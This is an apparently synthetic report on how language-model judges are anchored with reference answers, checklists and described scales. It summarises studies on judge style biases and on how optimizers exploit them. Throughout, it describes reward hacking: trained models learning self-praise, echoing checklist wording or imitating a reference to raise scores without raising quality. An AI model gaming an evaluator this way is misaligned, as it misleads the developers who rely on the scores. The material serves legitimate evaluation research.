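# Reference answers, checklists and described scales as anchors for language-model judges

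## Judge scores and three ways to anchor them

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually text written by another model. Developers use judges for answers that no program can check directly, such as essays, medical advice or explanations for beginners. The judge receives a question, an answer and an instruction, and returns a verdict in a format that software can read. Some verdicts are used in published rankings of models. Others are used to train new models, where a flaw in the judge does more harm because training pushes the new model towards whatever the judge scores highly.

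A judge can read one answer and return a number, or read two and name the better one. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose paired comparison for most of their tests of judges, reasoning that a judge without a reference answer has trouble scoring a single answer objectively. Such a judge has no standard for what a 7 out of 10 means. An anchor is material given to the judge that defines what a score means. The three common forms are a reference answer, a checklist of yes-or-no items, and a scale with a written description at each point.

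### How an optimizer uses the score

An optimizer is any process that changes text, prompts or model weights to raise the judge's score. The simplest one has a model write several answers to a question, say sixteen, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This doesn't change the model, so the selected answer can only be as strange as the answers the model already writes.

Prompt rewriting searches over instructions instead of individual answers. A program tries variants of the writing model's instruction, has the judge score the answers each one produces, keeps the highest-scoring variant and repeats from there. If a phrase like "sound certain" happens to raise scores, it stays in the instruction and affects every later answer.

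Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. For each prompt, the model writes one or more responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Over hundreds of steps, a behavior that was rare at the start can become routine.

### Style preferences

A style preference is a judge's tendency to reward form, such as length or a confident tone, apart from quality. For example, *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers formatted in markdown, the markup behind headings and bullet points, with plain-prose versions of the same content. On 30 pairs that two people also compared, the people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, though 30 pairs is a small sample.

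*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists earlier studies in which judges also favoured an authoritative voice and fluent style, regardless of the facts. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge can give high scores to answers that explicitly claim to be correct, even when the judge is using a checklist.

The preference about length has the longest history of any style preference, and it no longer always favors longer answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers and asked seven judges to compare them again. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, rewarded the padding. All five models from 2026 penalized it, often enough to prefer the worse answer when the better one was padded. An emotional tone still swayed them. Today's judges therefore don't simply like long answers, at least in paired comparison, the only format tested,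 and under a prompt that told every judge to ignore length. A judge that marks down padding still rewards form, in this case brevity.

Nobody has to tell an optimizer about any of this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score $J$ as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The optimizer receives only $J$. If all sixteen drafts in the earlier example are correct and equally clear, $r_{\text{true}}$ hardly varies among them, but $B$ still does. Apart from noise, the winner is then the draft whose form the judge's biases favor most. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step.

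Wang and colleagues also measured what affects how quickly a model picks up a judge's bias. They added a known bonus for one feature to a judge's score and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total. The model picked up a bonus sooner if the feature was already correlated with good answers. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it picked up a bonus for certain words around step 116. It didn't pick up a bonus for self-praise, which early in training was more common among failed answers than successful ones, until about step 478. Once the model had picked up a bonus, how fast the feature spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When asked, the model produced self-praise 95% of the time but a rigid format only 66% of the time, and the format spread more slowly. Because the researchers added these bonuses themselves, the results are evidence about how a model finds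 a bias, but not about how large the biases of ordinary judges are.

### One question, scored four ways

Take the question "Why does the Moon show phases?" A judge with no anchor might receive this:

> Rate the answer below from 1 to 10 for overall quality. Reply with the number only.

The result is a holistic score, meaning a single overall score or preference given without an anchor. Now suppose that two answers come in. One is plain:

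> The Sun lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles the Earth about once a month, we see a changing share of the lit half, from none of it to all of it.

The other is fluent and wrong:

> Great question! Here is the complete and scientifically accurate explanation. The Sun lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon glides along its orbit, the Earth's shadow sweeps across that bright face and carves it into crescents and quarters. At full moon, the Moon stands on the far side of the Earth from the Sun, and the shadow slips away entirely.

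The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the Moon's phases. A capable judge will probably catch the mistake, but the instruction doesn't specify how much a mistake should lower the score, or whether the warmth and extra detail should offset any of that.

A reference answer is a response that the evaluator takes as good or correct and shows to the judge for comparison. For the Moon it could be:

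> Half of the Moon is in sunlight. As the Moon orbits the Earth, the part of the sunlit half that faces us changes, and we call the changing shapes phases. At full moon the Moon is on the far side of the Earth from the Sun, and we see the whole sunlit half. The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases.

The judge then scores how well an answer agrees with the reference. The reference supplies the correct science, but a judge that went by resemblance would favour the wrong answer, because it shares "orbit", "full moon" and "the Earth's shadow" with the reference and the plain answer shares none of them.

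A checklist is a list of yes-or-no items, often weighted, whose verdicts add up to a score. Many papers call it a rubric, a word from schoolteaching that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, also apply to lists of qualities scored by degree. A prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) asks for items that call for a clear yes or no, measure exactly one thing, do not overlap and fit the case at hand. Four such items for the Moon, with weights made up for the purpose:

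| Item | Weight | Plain answer | Fluent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the Sun lights half of the Moon | 3 | met | met |
| Says that we see a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits | 4 | met | not met |
| Says where the Moon stands at a named phase | 1 | not met | met |
| Does not blame the Earth's shadow for the phases | 2 | met | not met |

The item about the shadow is an absence item, which requires something undesirable to be missing. The rest are presence items and reward an answer for containing something. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a standard formula for the score:

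$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

$K$ is the number of items, $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the item as met and 0 if not. The plain answer scores (3 + 4 + 2)/10 = 0.9, and the fluent wrong answer scores (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4.

That order is right, but 0.4 is generous for an answer that gets the cause wrong. The answer earns points for true statements about side matters. A blank page would score 0.2 because it never mentions the shadow. If a careless judge mistook the sentence about the shadow sweeping across the bright face for an explanation of the changing share we see, the wrong answer would score 0.8.

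A described scale is a numerical scale with a written description of what earns each point:

1. Gives no cause, or a wrong one such as the Earth's shadow.
2. Mentions sunlight or the Moon's orbit but connects neither with the phases.
3. Connects the phases with the Moon's position but leaves out the lit half.
4. Explains that we see a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits.
5. Does all of that and says where the Moon stands at a named phase.

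The plain answer gets a 4, and the wrong one gets a 1 whatever else it contains, because the description of a 1 includes its error. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, uses five-point scales based on the same principle. Each level includes the requirements of the level below, and certain failures force a score of 1 so that good work elsewhere cannot hide them. The scale is coarse, however. In its middle range, the judge still has to decide how much explanation is enough, and style preferences could plausibly affect that decision.

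### Anchors in use

Evaluators now use anchors both in published tests and as training rewards. A prominent example is HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 checklist items, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The physicians wrote items specific to each conversation and gave each item a value between −10 and +10 points. In one example quoted by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". In another, it loses 8 points if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the items in their selection described content to avoid. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the version hosted by the UK government's evaluation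 library, the judge receives the whole conversation with one item at a time, so grading a single answer may take 10 to 20 calls.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that differs a little from the one above. It adds up the points for all items met, including penalties, and divides by the total positive points available. Suppose the Moon checklist replaced its absence item with a penalty of 2 points for blaming the shadow. The plain answer would score 7/8, or about 0.88, the wrong answer (3 + 1 − 2)/8 = 0.25, and the blank page 0. The wrong answer would score noticeably lower than under the earlier formula, even though the four judgements are the same.

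Response length still affects scores based on physician-written items. Inspect Evals puts 39% of the items under completeness and 8% under communication quality, so a longer answer has many more chances to gain points than to lose them for rambling. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical tests, left out the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well enough. The index instead uses HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built on clinicians' queries, and reports a score adjusted for response length.

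### Two claims to test

The argument for anchors is that they leave an optimizer less to gain from style preferences. A cheerful opening or a promise of scientific accuracy, for example, meets none of the four Moon items. The argument against them is that an optimizer could learn to echo an item's wording or copy the look of a reference answer without meeting the item or matching the answer's substance, which this report calls surface matching. A checklist that leaves out something important can also fail even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its untrained version on the checklist but lost to it in comparisons without one. Both arguments could easily be right, in which case the useful question is which effect is larger for each kind of anchor.

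Theory can show what selection does to a flawed score under stated assumptions, but not how flawed real judges are. Agreement studies compare judges with human raters, usually on text that nobody has optimized, so high agreement may not hold once text is optimized against the judge. Experiments that change only the surface of an answer can isolate one style preference at a time, but an optimizer may well find one the experimenter did not test. Training runs come closest to the case that matters. In these, the optimizer raises a training judge's score, and ideally a stronger judge or panel, the check judge, scores the same outputs without being the target. The check judge is not ground truth, so *Rubric Dropout* looks at the direction in which the two judges' scores move and ignores the size of the gap between them. A fixed bias can shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but it cannot make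 the check judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. Searches over texts or prompts show whether the same problem appears even when no weights change. Trials that alter the anchor itself, by dropping items or swapping the reference, give the most direct evidence of cause, provided everything else stays the same.

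## What theory predicts under selection

An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring draft selects for everything that raises the score. Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of quality, bias and noise. Selection raises all three terms, since each contributes to most winning scores. The important quantity is each term's share of the increase.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives that proportion for the simplest case, in which the score $J$ is quality $Q$ plus an independent error $Z$:

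$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid J = j] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + (j - \mathbb{E}[J])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula is exact when quality and error both follow normal distributions. If half of the variation in scores comes from quality, half of the extra score is extra quality. $Z$ includes both bias and noise. Averaging several gradings shrinks the noise, which changes from one grading to the next, but not the bias, which recurs each time. The examples below therefore leave out noise.

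### Sixteen drafts and a biased judge

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts and a judge picks the one it scores highest. Each score is the draft's quality plus the judge's bias towards it. Quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winner's score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Quality and bias each contribute about 1.25 of that. With an unbiased judge, the quality of the draft picked from the same 16 would average about 1.77 above the mean.

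Suppose an anchor halves the standard deviation of the bias to 0.5 and changes nothing else. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. The winner's score is about 1.98 above the mean, of which about 1.58 is quality and 0.40 is bias. The case for such an anchor is that it cuts the gain in bias by about two-thirds and recovers most of the lost quality.

The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is optimistic. If it holds, selection always improves the answer, even with a badly biased judge. Wang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for a worse outcome, in which average bias grows while average quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found real cases in which quality rose and then fell as optimization continued, so at least one assumption of the simple model must fail in practice.

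Bias and quality could be negatively correlated, for instance if a model's answers sound most certain where they are least accurate. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, best-of-16 selection lowers quality by about 0.22. If an anchor halves that standard deviation and leaves the correlation unchanged, the same selection raises quality by about 0.79.

Bad answers may also get more erratic scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for tasks with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all normal. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, picking the best of a few drafts helps and picking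 the best of very many does harm. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

drafts. With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, that is about 7 drafts. Reduce the 1.5 to 1.25 and it is about 3,000. The formula is only an approximation, but it suggests that an anchor could do a lot of good just by stopping the judge from occasionally giving a wrong answer a very high score.

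The benefit of selection also depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when true quality is bounded and the error is independent and normal, best-of-N selection keeps improving as N grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, the selected draft ends up no better on average than a random one, because a very high score then almost always reflects a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports simulations with up to 65,536 drafts that fit this pattern. In tests on real answers, however, Gui and colleagues found such failures only rarely, and only in code generation. Those tests used reward models, which are networks trained to output a score, on tasks with checkable answers, so a judge grading essays could well behave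 differently.

### When the checklist leaves something out

The second example starts from a judge that makes no mistakes. It measures the part of quality that a checklist covers exactly, and that part again varies across 16 independent drafts with a standard deviation of 1. The winner gains 1.77 on the listed part. Suppose the unlisted part, say brevity, falls by $k$ for each unit gained on the listed part. Total quality then changes by

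$$(1 - k) \times 1.77$$

At $k = 0.5$ quality rises by about 0.89, at $k = 1$ it doesn't change, and at $k = 1.5$ it falls by about 0.89. The checklist score rises by 1.77 in every case, even when quality falls, which is the case against anchors. Like the first example, this is only an illustration, because real judges misread items and $k$ may not be fixed.

The same formula applies here. The score exceeds true quality by $k$ times the gain on the listed part, so the omission acts as a bias even though every verdict is correct. Only improving the list, rather than the judge, can remove this bias.

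The usual explanation for a fall in the unlisted part is that the two parts compete for something limited, such as the reader's attention or the length of the answer. An answer that grows longer to meet more presence items, for example, becomes less concise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such competition. It considers an optimizer whose objective covers only some of the attributes a person values, under a constraint that forces trade-offs among all of them. If the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimizer could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for more of a listed one. A further result assumes, roughly, that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for an unlimited loss in one omitted attribute. In that case, for any chosen level of utility, the person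 ends up below it if that attribute can fall far enough.

One of their examples shows how $k$ can change as the attributes in the objective rise. A content feed has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Their squares may add up to at most 100, and the total value is their plain sum. Suppose the objective covers only the first two and, for illustration, that these start at 3 each. That leaves room for 6.4 each in the others, for a total of 18.8. At first, the others fall by less than the first two rise, and the total peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. After that, the others fall by more than the first two rise. The total ends at 14.1, with the first two at 7.07 each and the others at 0. In terms of the earlier example, $k$ starts at about 0.5, passes 1 at the peak and keeps rising.

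An incomplete checklist can therefore be a good guide early in training and a bad one later. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a typical course of checklist training in which the reward rises throughout, while the quality of the text improves and then declines. In its example from chat training, the score on items about conciseness fell steadily as the total rose. Those items were on the checklist, so listing a quality isn't enough to protect it if many other items reward text that lacks it.

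*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the problem to the way checklists add up. Each item adds a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a model can meet easy items in place of the one that matters. The proposed remedy groups related items and rewards a group only if the answer meets all of them. On the Moon checklist, an answer could then get no credit for stating where the Moon stands at a named phase unless it also got the cause right. Easy items would no longer make up for a missed hard item in the same group, but a quality that no item mentions would still go unrewarded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives factual precision, relevance and conciseness as examples of qualities a checklist can miss.

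Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The uncovered dimensions never get more effort than they would under the best possible division, and total quality is lower than it could have been. But a trained model can fall short of the best possible answer and still improve on the untrained model, and most developers would accept that. The assumption of a fixed budget is also open to question. Training on a checklist might teach a model to reason more carefully, which would improve unlisted qualities as well and make $k$ negative, a possibility the mathematics doesn't rule out.

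### Resemblance to one good answer

As the fluent wrong answer about the Moon showed, a judge that goes by resemblance can reward shared wording. It can also penalize a correct answer that is worded differently, such as this one:

> If you hold a ball above your head in a dark room with one lamp and turn slowly on the spot, the lamp always lights half of the ball. You see almost none of that half while you face the lamp, and more and more of it as you turn away. In the same way, the amount we see of the Moon's lit half changes as the Moon goes round us.

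This answer shares very little wording with the reference given earlier, so the judge would place it below a near copy. In the score formula, the bias is negative for good answers that differ from the reference and positive for any answer that borrows its wording. An optimizer can gain from both biases by imitating the reference and avoiding other good explanations.

A checklist can avoid this problem. The item "says that we see a changing share of the lit half as the Moon orbits" fits the ball-and-lamp explanation as well as the textbook one. The advantage shrinks if someone writes the items by going through a single reference sentence by sentence, because incidental details then become requirements. It is also smaller for questions like "In what year did people first land on the Moon?", where good answers mostly look alike and a reference does little harm. Prompt writers usually want judges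 to use a reference as a source of facts rather than a text to match, and judges can do this, but they sometimes mark down valid alternative solutions.

Reference answers and checklists also fail differently on the best answers. If a judge scores answers by their resemblance to a reference, a copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, and an answer that improves on it loses points. A checklist gives the same score to every answer that meets all its items, so the judge has no basis for preferring an excellent answer to one that merely passes. A five-point described scale has the same limitation, with even fewer possible scores.

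### Why errors near the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove that such failures at the top do most of the damage in training. They measure the quality of a response by its percentile among the responses of the untrained model, so a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of them. A flawed judge puts the responses in a different order. Let $f^{-1}(u)$ be the true percentile of the response that the judge places at percentile $u$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a known ideal outcome, in which the model makes a response at judged percentile $u$ more likely in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The true percentile after training, $\bar{q}$, is then on average

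$$\bar{q} = \frac{\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du}{\int_0^1 w(u)\, du}, \qquad w(u) = e^{u/\beta}$$

Because the weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially, the judge's mistakes about the responses it ranks highest affect the average far more than its other mistakes. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value chosen here for illustration, the top tenth of responses carries 63% of the weight, and a perfect judge brings the average to 0.90. If the judge swaps the worst tenth of responses with the tenth just below the median, the average drops by less than 0.002. If it swaps the best tenth with the tenth just above the median, the average drops by about 0.25, to 0.65.

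Those two judges are mirror images of each other and put the same share of pairs in the right order, so a test that counted correctly ordered pairs from the untrained model would score them equally. The theorem also shows that the trained model moves equally far from its starting point under either judge, so a developer who watched only that distance would see no warning.

Best-of-N selection also takes most of its winners from the top of the score distribution. In Gui and colleagues' formula, a response at judged percentile $u$ wins with weight $N u^{N-1}$, so with 16 drafts, half of all winners come from about the top 4% of scores. In one of their simulations, selection eventually lowered quality even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

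The theorem assumes that the judge's scores are spread evenly over the same range as true quality, that each score corresponds to one quality level, and that training reaches its ideal outcome. Real checklists produce many ties, and real training stops well short of the ideal. The top of the range probably still matters most under these conditions, but the exact figures would not hold.

### Checklists that separate excellent answers from good ones

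To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on each of several versions of the checklists. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist for each prompt from the prompt alone. In the others, it then used one or more pairs of responses to the prompt to revise the checklist so that it could tell strong responses apart. One version used a "good" pair, written by Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and others used one or four "great" pairs, written by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A final version used four great pairs drawn from a varied pool of 16 leading models.

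For a diagnosis question about a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 18 out of 20 on the first checklist. The revised checklist added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another about other nerves the clot might affect. Only one response met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

*Chasing the Tail* also reports results for reward models trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between responses, which serve as a comparison without an anchor. These are the results on health questions:

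| Source of the training reward | Share of comparisons won | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the base model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Checklist from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Checklist revised with 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Checklist revised with 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
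| Checklist revised with 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Checklist revised with 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The plain checklist did no better than the reward model trained on the base model's own responses, and it won fewer comparisons. Any benefit came from the revisions. In longer training runs on health and finance questions, models trained on less refined checklists peaked early, then declined quickly. The most refined checklists postponed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it.

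Adding responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the reward model's training pairs raised the share of comparisons the trained model won from 26.8% to 30.7% but did not change its HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned surface features that GPT-4.1 favors. When GPT-4.1 instead used one pair of Gemini responses per prompt to revise a checklist, the trained model won fewer comparisons (26.5%) but had a higher HealthBench score. We would expect this result if turning examples into explicit checklist items filters out some of their style.

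The team also checked how often each checklist agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference between two responses. For pairs of stronger responses, agreement rose from 40.3% with the plain checklist to 49.2% after revision with four great pairs. For pairs of weaker responses, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. This fits the theorem, but the team counted ties as errors, so part of the improvement may come from fewer ties. The checklists based on diverse pairs also agreed slightly less often on strong responses, at 47.9%, yet produced the best trained model, so accuracy on strong responses evidently doesn't fully explain the training results.

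A more serious limitation is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the final comparisons. The team chose this to keep disagreement between two models from confounding the results, but a higher share of wins could partly reflect a closer match with GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is stronger evidence because physicians wrote those items. But HealthBench is also a checklist, so it measures little of what checklists tend to leave out. The experiment supports the first worked example much more than it tests the second.

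Which of the two examples applies depends on two quantities that neither theory nor this experiment provides. The first is how much a given anchor reduces the variation that bias adds to scores, relative to the variation in true quality. The second is $k$, which may differ between medical advice and fiction and may change during training. Both need to be measured on the answers that an optimizer selects.

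## Agreement with human raters and between judges

Judges are most commonly tested with agreement studies, which measure how often a judge's verdicts on ordinary answers match people's. These studies can show whether an anchor makes a judge more accurate before any optimization, and can reveal when an anchor misleads it.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recalls an encouraging early result, in which strong judges agreed with people's preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time. Whether 80% is good depends on what a judge could get without reading anything. If it picks the better of two answers, guessing gives 50%. If it marks single answers as right or wrong, and 80% of them are right, a judge that passes everything also scores 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

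$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.8 and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For scores with many possible values, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the answers in the same order, even if one scores every answer three points higher.

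### What a good reference adds

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests for reference answers. The test used 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer, on tasks ranging from everyday instructions to conversations and summaries. Eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judged every pair twice, once in each order. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11, wrote the references.

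| What the prompt tells the judge | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer (a standard prompt) | none | 72.3% |
| Pick the better answer (the team's own prompt) | none | 73.7% |
| Pick the better answer, with a reference supplied | written by the judge | 73.3% |
| Pick the better answer, with a reference supplied | written by GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| Pick the answer more similar to the reference | written by GPT-4o | 77.7% |
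| Pick the better answer, using the reference as a guide | written by GPT-4o | 79.1% |

The best prompt beats the standard one by 6.8 points, but part of that gain is unrelated to references, because the team's prompts also give advice about facts and brevity. A closer comparison, with the team's own prompt without a reference, gives a gain of 5.4 points. That figure is approximate, since averaging the individual judges' results gives a gain of about 4 points, from 75.8% without a reference to 80.0% with one.

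Giving the judge GPT-4o's answer without explaining how to use it helped little. Accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 73.3% when the judge wrote its own reference for the same prompt. Most of the gain came from adding instructions to check facts against the reference, study how it carries out the instruction, and mark down content that goes beyond it.

That last piece of advice is a little worrying because it would penalize the ball-and-lamp explanation of the Moon's phases, and any answer that adds something useful that the reference lacks. It evidently did little harm on these pairs, perhaps because most extra content in ordinary answers is padding.

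The prompt based only on similarity to the reference did nearly as well as the best one, with an accuracy of 77.7%, though under it shared words or formatting didn't count unless the answer did what the instruction asked. On ordinary answers, then, resemblance to a good reference is a fairly reliable guide to which answer people prefer. This makes it hard to tell from an agreement study whether a judge uses the reference for its facts or rewards likeness to it. The difference would matter a great deal once an optimizer started to produce imitations of the reference.

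The weaker judges gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% with the team's prompt without a reference to 69.6% with one, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5 14B slipped from 83.3% to 82.4%. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, it rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with the best prompt but fell to 84.6% with the similarity prompt. Judges in use today are stronger than all of these, so they probably gain little from a reference, as GPT-4o did, and may do worse if prompted to match answers to it.

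A better reference might still help a strong judge. From a dataset of 319 pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look appealing, the team picked 23 that GPT-4o had misjudged. A language-processing expert improved the references for these pairs without seeing the answers or the human labels. GPT-4o's accuracy across all 319 pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about 5 of the 23. But since GPT-4o had got all 23 wrong, its score on them could only go up. The similar rise for the newer GPT-4.1, from 86.7% to 88.6%, is better evidence, though the two models probably find many of the same pairs hard.

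References also helped when the judges rated one answer at a time from 1 to 5, the format that many training methods need. With references, the 11 open judges gave the better answer the higher rating 73.6% of the time, up from 67.8%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so 81.7% of the time on average, up from 80.0%. These percentages don't show whether a 4 means the same thing from one question to the next.

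### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a reference inherits its mistakes. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how severe this problem can be. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of conversation. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the team dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

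The judges received several kinds of reference. Some were the human solutions. Others were human solutions that an editor had altered so that the style stayed much the same but the final result was wrong. The following results cover the questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly:

| Reference shown to the judge | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person | 0.61 |
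| From a different question, chosen at random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Written by a person, then made wrong | 0.21 |

A judge that relied on its own knowledge when the reference was wrong would have stayed near 0.46. The drop to 0.21 means that the judges often followed the wrong reference. This reliance is useful when the reference is correct, because it leaves a judge less room to reward a confident tone.

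Judges do worst when they write their own reference for a question they can't answer correctly. When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.86 to 0.16. Such a judge marks down correct answers for disagreeing with its mistake and rewards answers that repeat it. With a human reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without one.

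The study's design favors the references, because the finance professionals marked the answers with the written solution in front of them, and a judge given that solution was working from the same document. It is somewhat reassuring that the checked GPT-4o references, which are worded differently from the human solutions, still produced about two-thirds of the gain. The judges also did more than compare words, since every judge with a human reference agreed with people better than standard word-overlap measures did using the same references.

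Since 2023, MT-Bench has graded its maths and reasoning answers against references written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15. Jeong (2026) examined model answers written by a language model for *OpenBioRQ*, a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the articles cited in these answers exist, but about 74% of the citations didn't support the claim attached to them. A language-model judge produced that estimate, and a judge from another developer produced almost the same one. Jeong therefore used the answers only as background for writing checklists.

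Mediocre references do much less harm to a judge's accuracy than false ones. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B references from weaker models and measured its accuracy on four of their datasets. It scored 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with references from the old 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, 85.0% with those from the mid-sized Mistral Nemo and 85.6% with those from GPT-4o. (Their text gives the no-reference score as 80.3%, which is the same judge's score on a single dataset.) The weak references probably did no harm because even a small model's answer to an everyday instruction is mostly sound, whereas the editor in the finance study had made every altered reference wrong.

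An older claim is that references stop judges from favouring their own answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers, and attributed this to the references. That explanation is plausible, but finding no bias in one set-up is weak evidence that the references removed it. The paper also reported that models could grade answers to questions they had failed to answer themselves, which fits the finance results.

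### Questions with many good answers

The case for a reference is strongest when a question has one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither a reference nor background knowledge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect cases, so guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judge relevant knowledge raised it to 0.852, and giving it a reference instead raised it to 0.919. Part of the gain from the reference arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge can hardly reject it.

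Summaries are different, because two good summaries of the same text can share few sentences. On 310 summaries, the study found that a reference led the judge to mark more correct sentences as wrong. It concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because the increase in these errors was not statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.133) and only just significant under another (p = 0.047).

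Shi and colleagues found no such harm on their own set of summaries, where a reference raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. The difference may be due to the tasks. A judge that compares two summaries can penalize both for departing from the reference and still rank them correctly, whereas a judge that checks one summary sentence by sentence may wrongly mark any departure as an error. Training rewards based on single scores could well have the same problem, in which case results from comparing pairs would be too optimistic for them.

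Using several references could make a judge less likely to reject a good answer because it differs from the reference. Shi and colleagues had each judge compare the same pair of answers several times, with references from different leading models, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The small gain might mean that a single reference excludes few good answers, or that leading models write such similar references that five exclude almost as many good answers as one.

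### Checklists that all judges share

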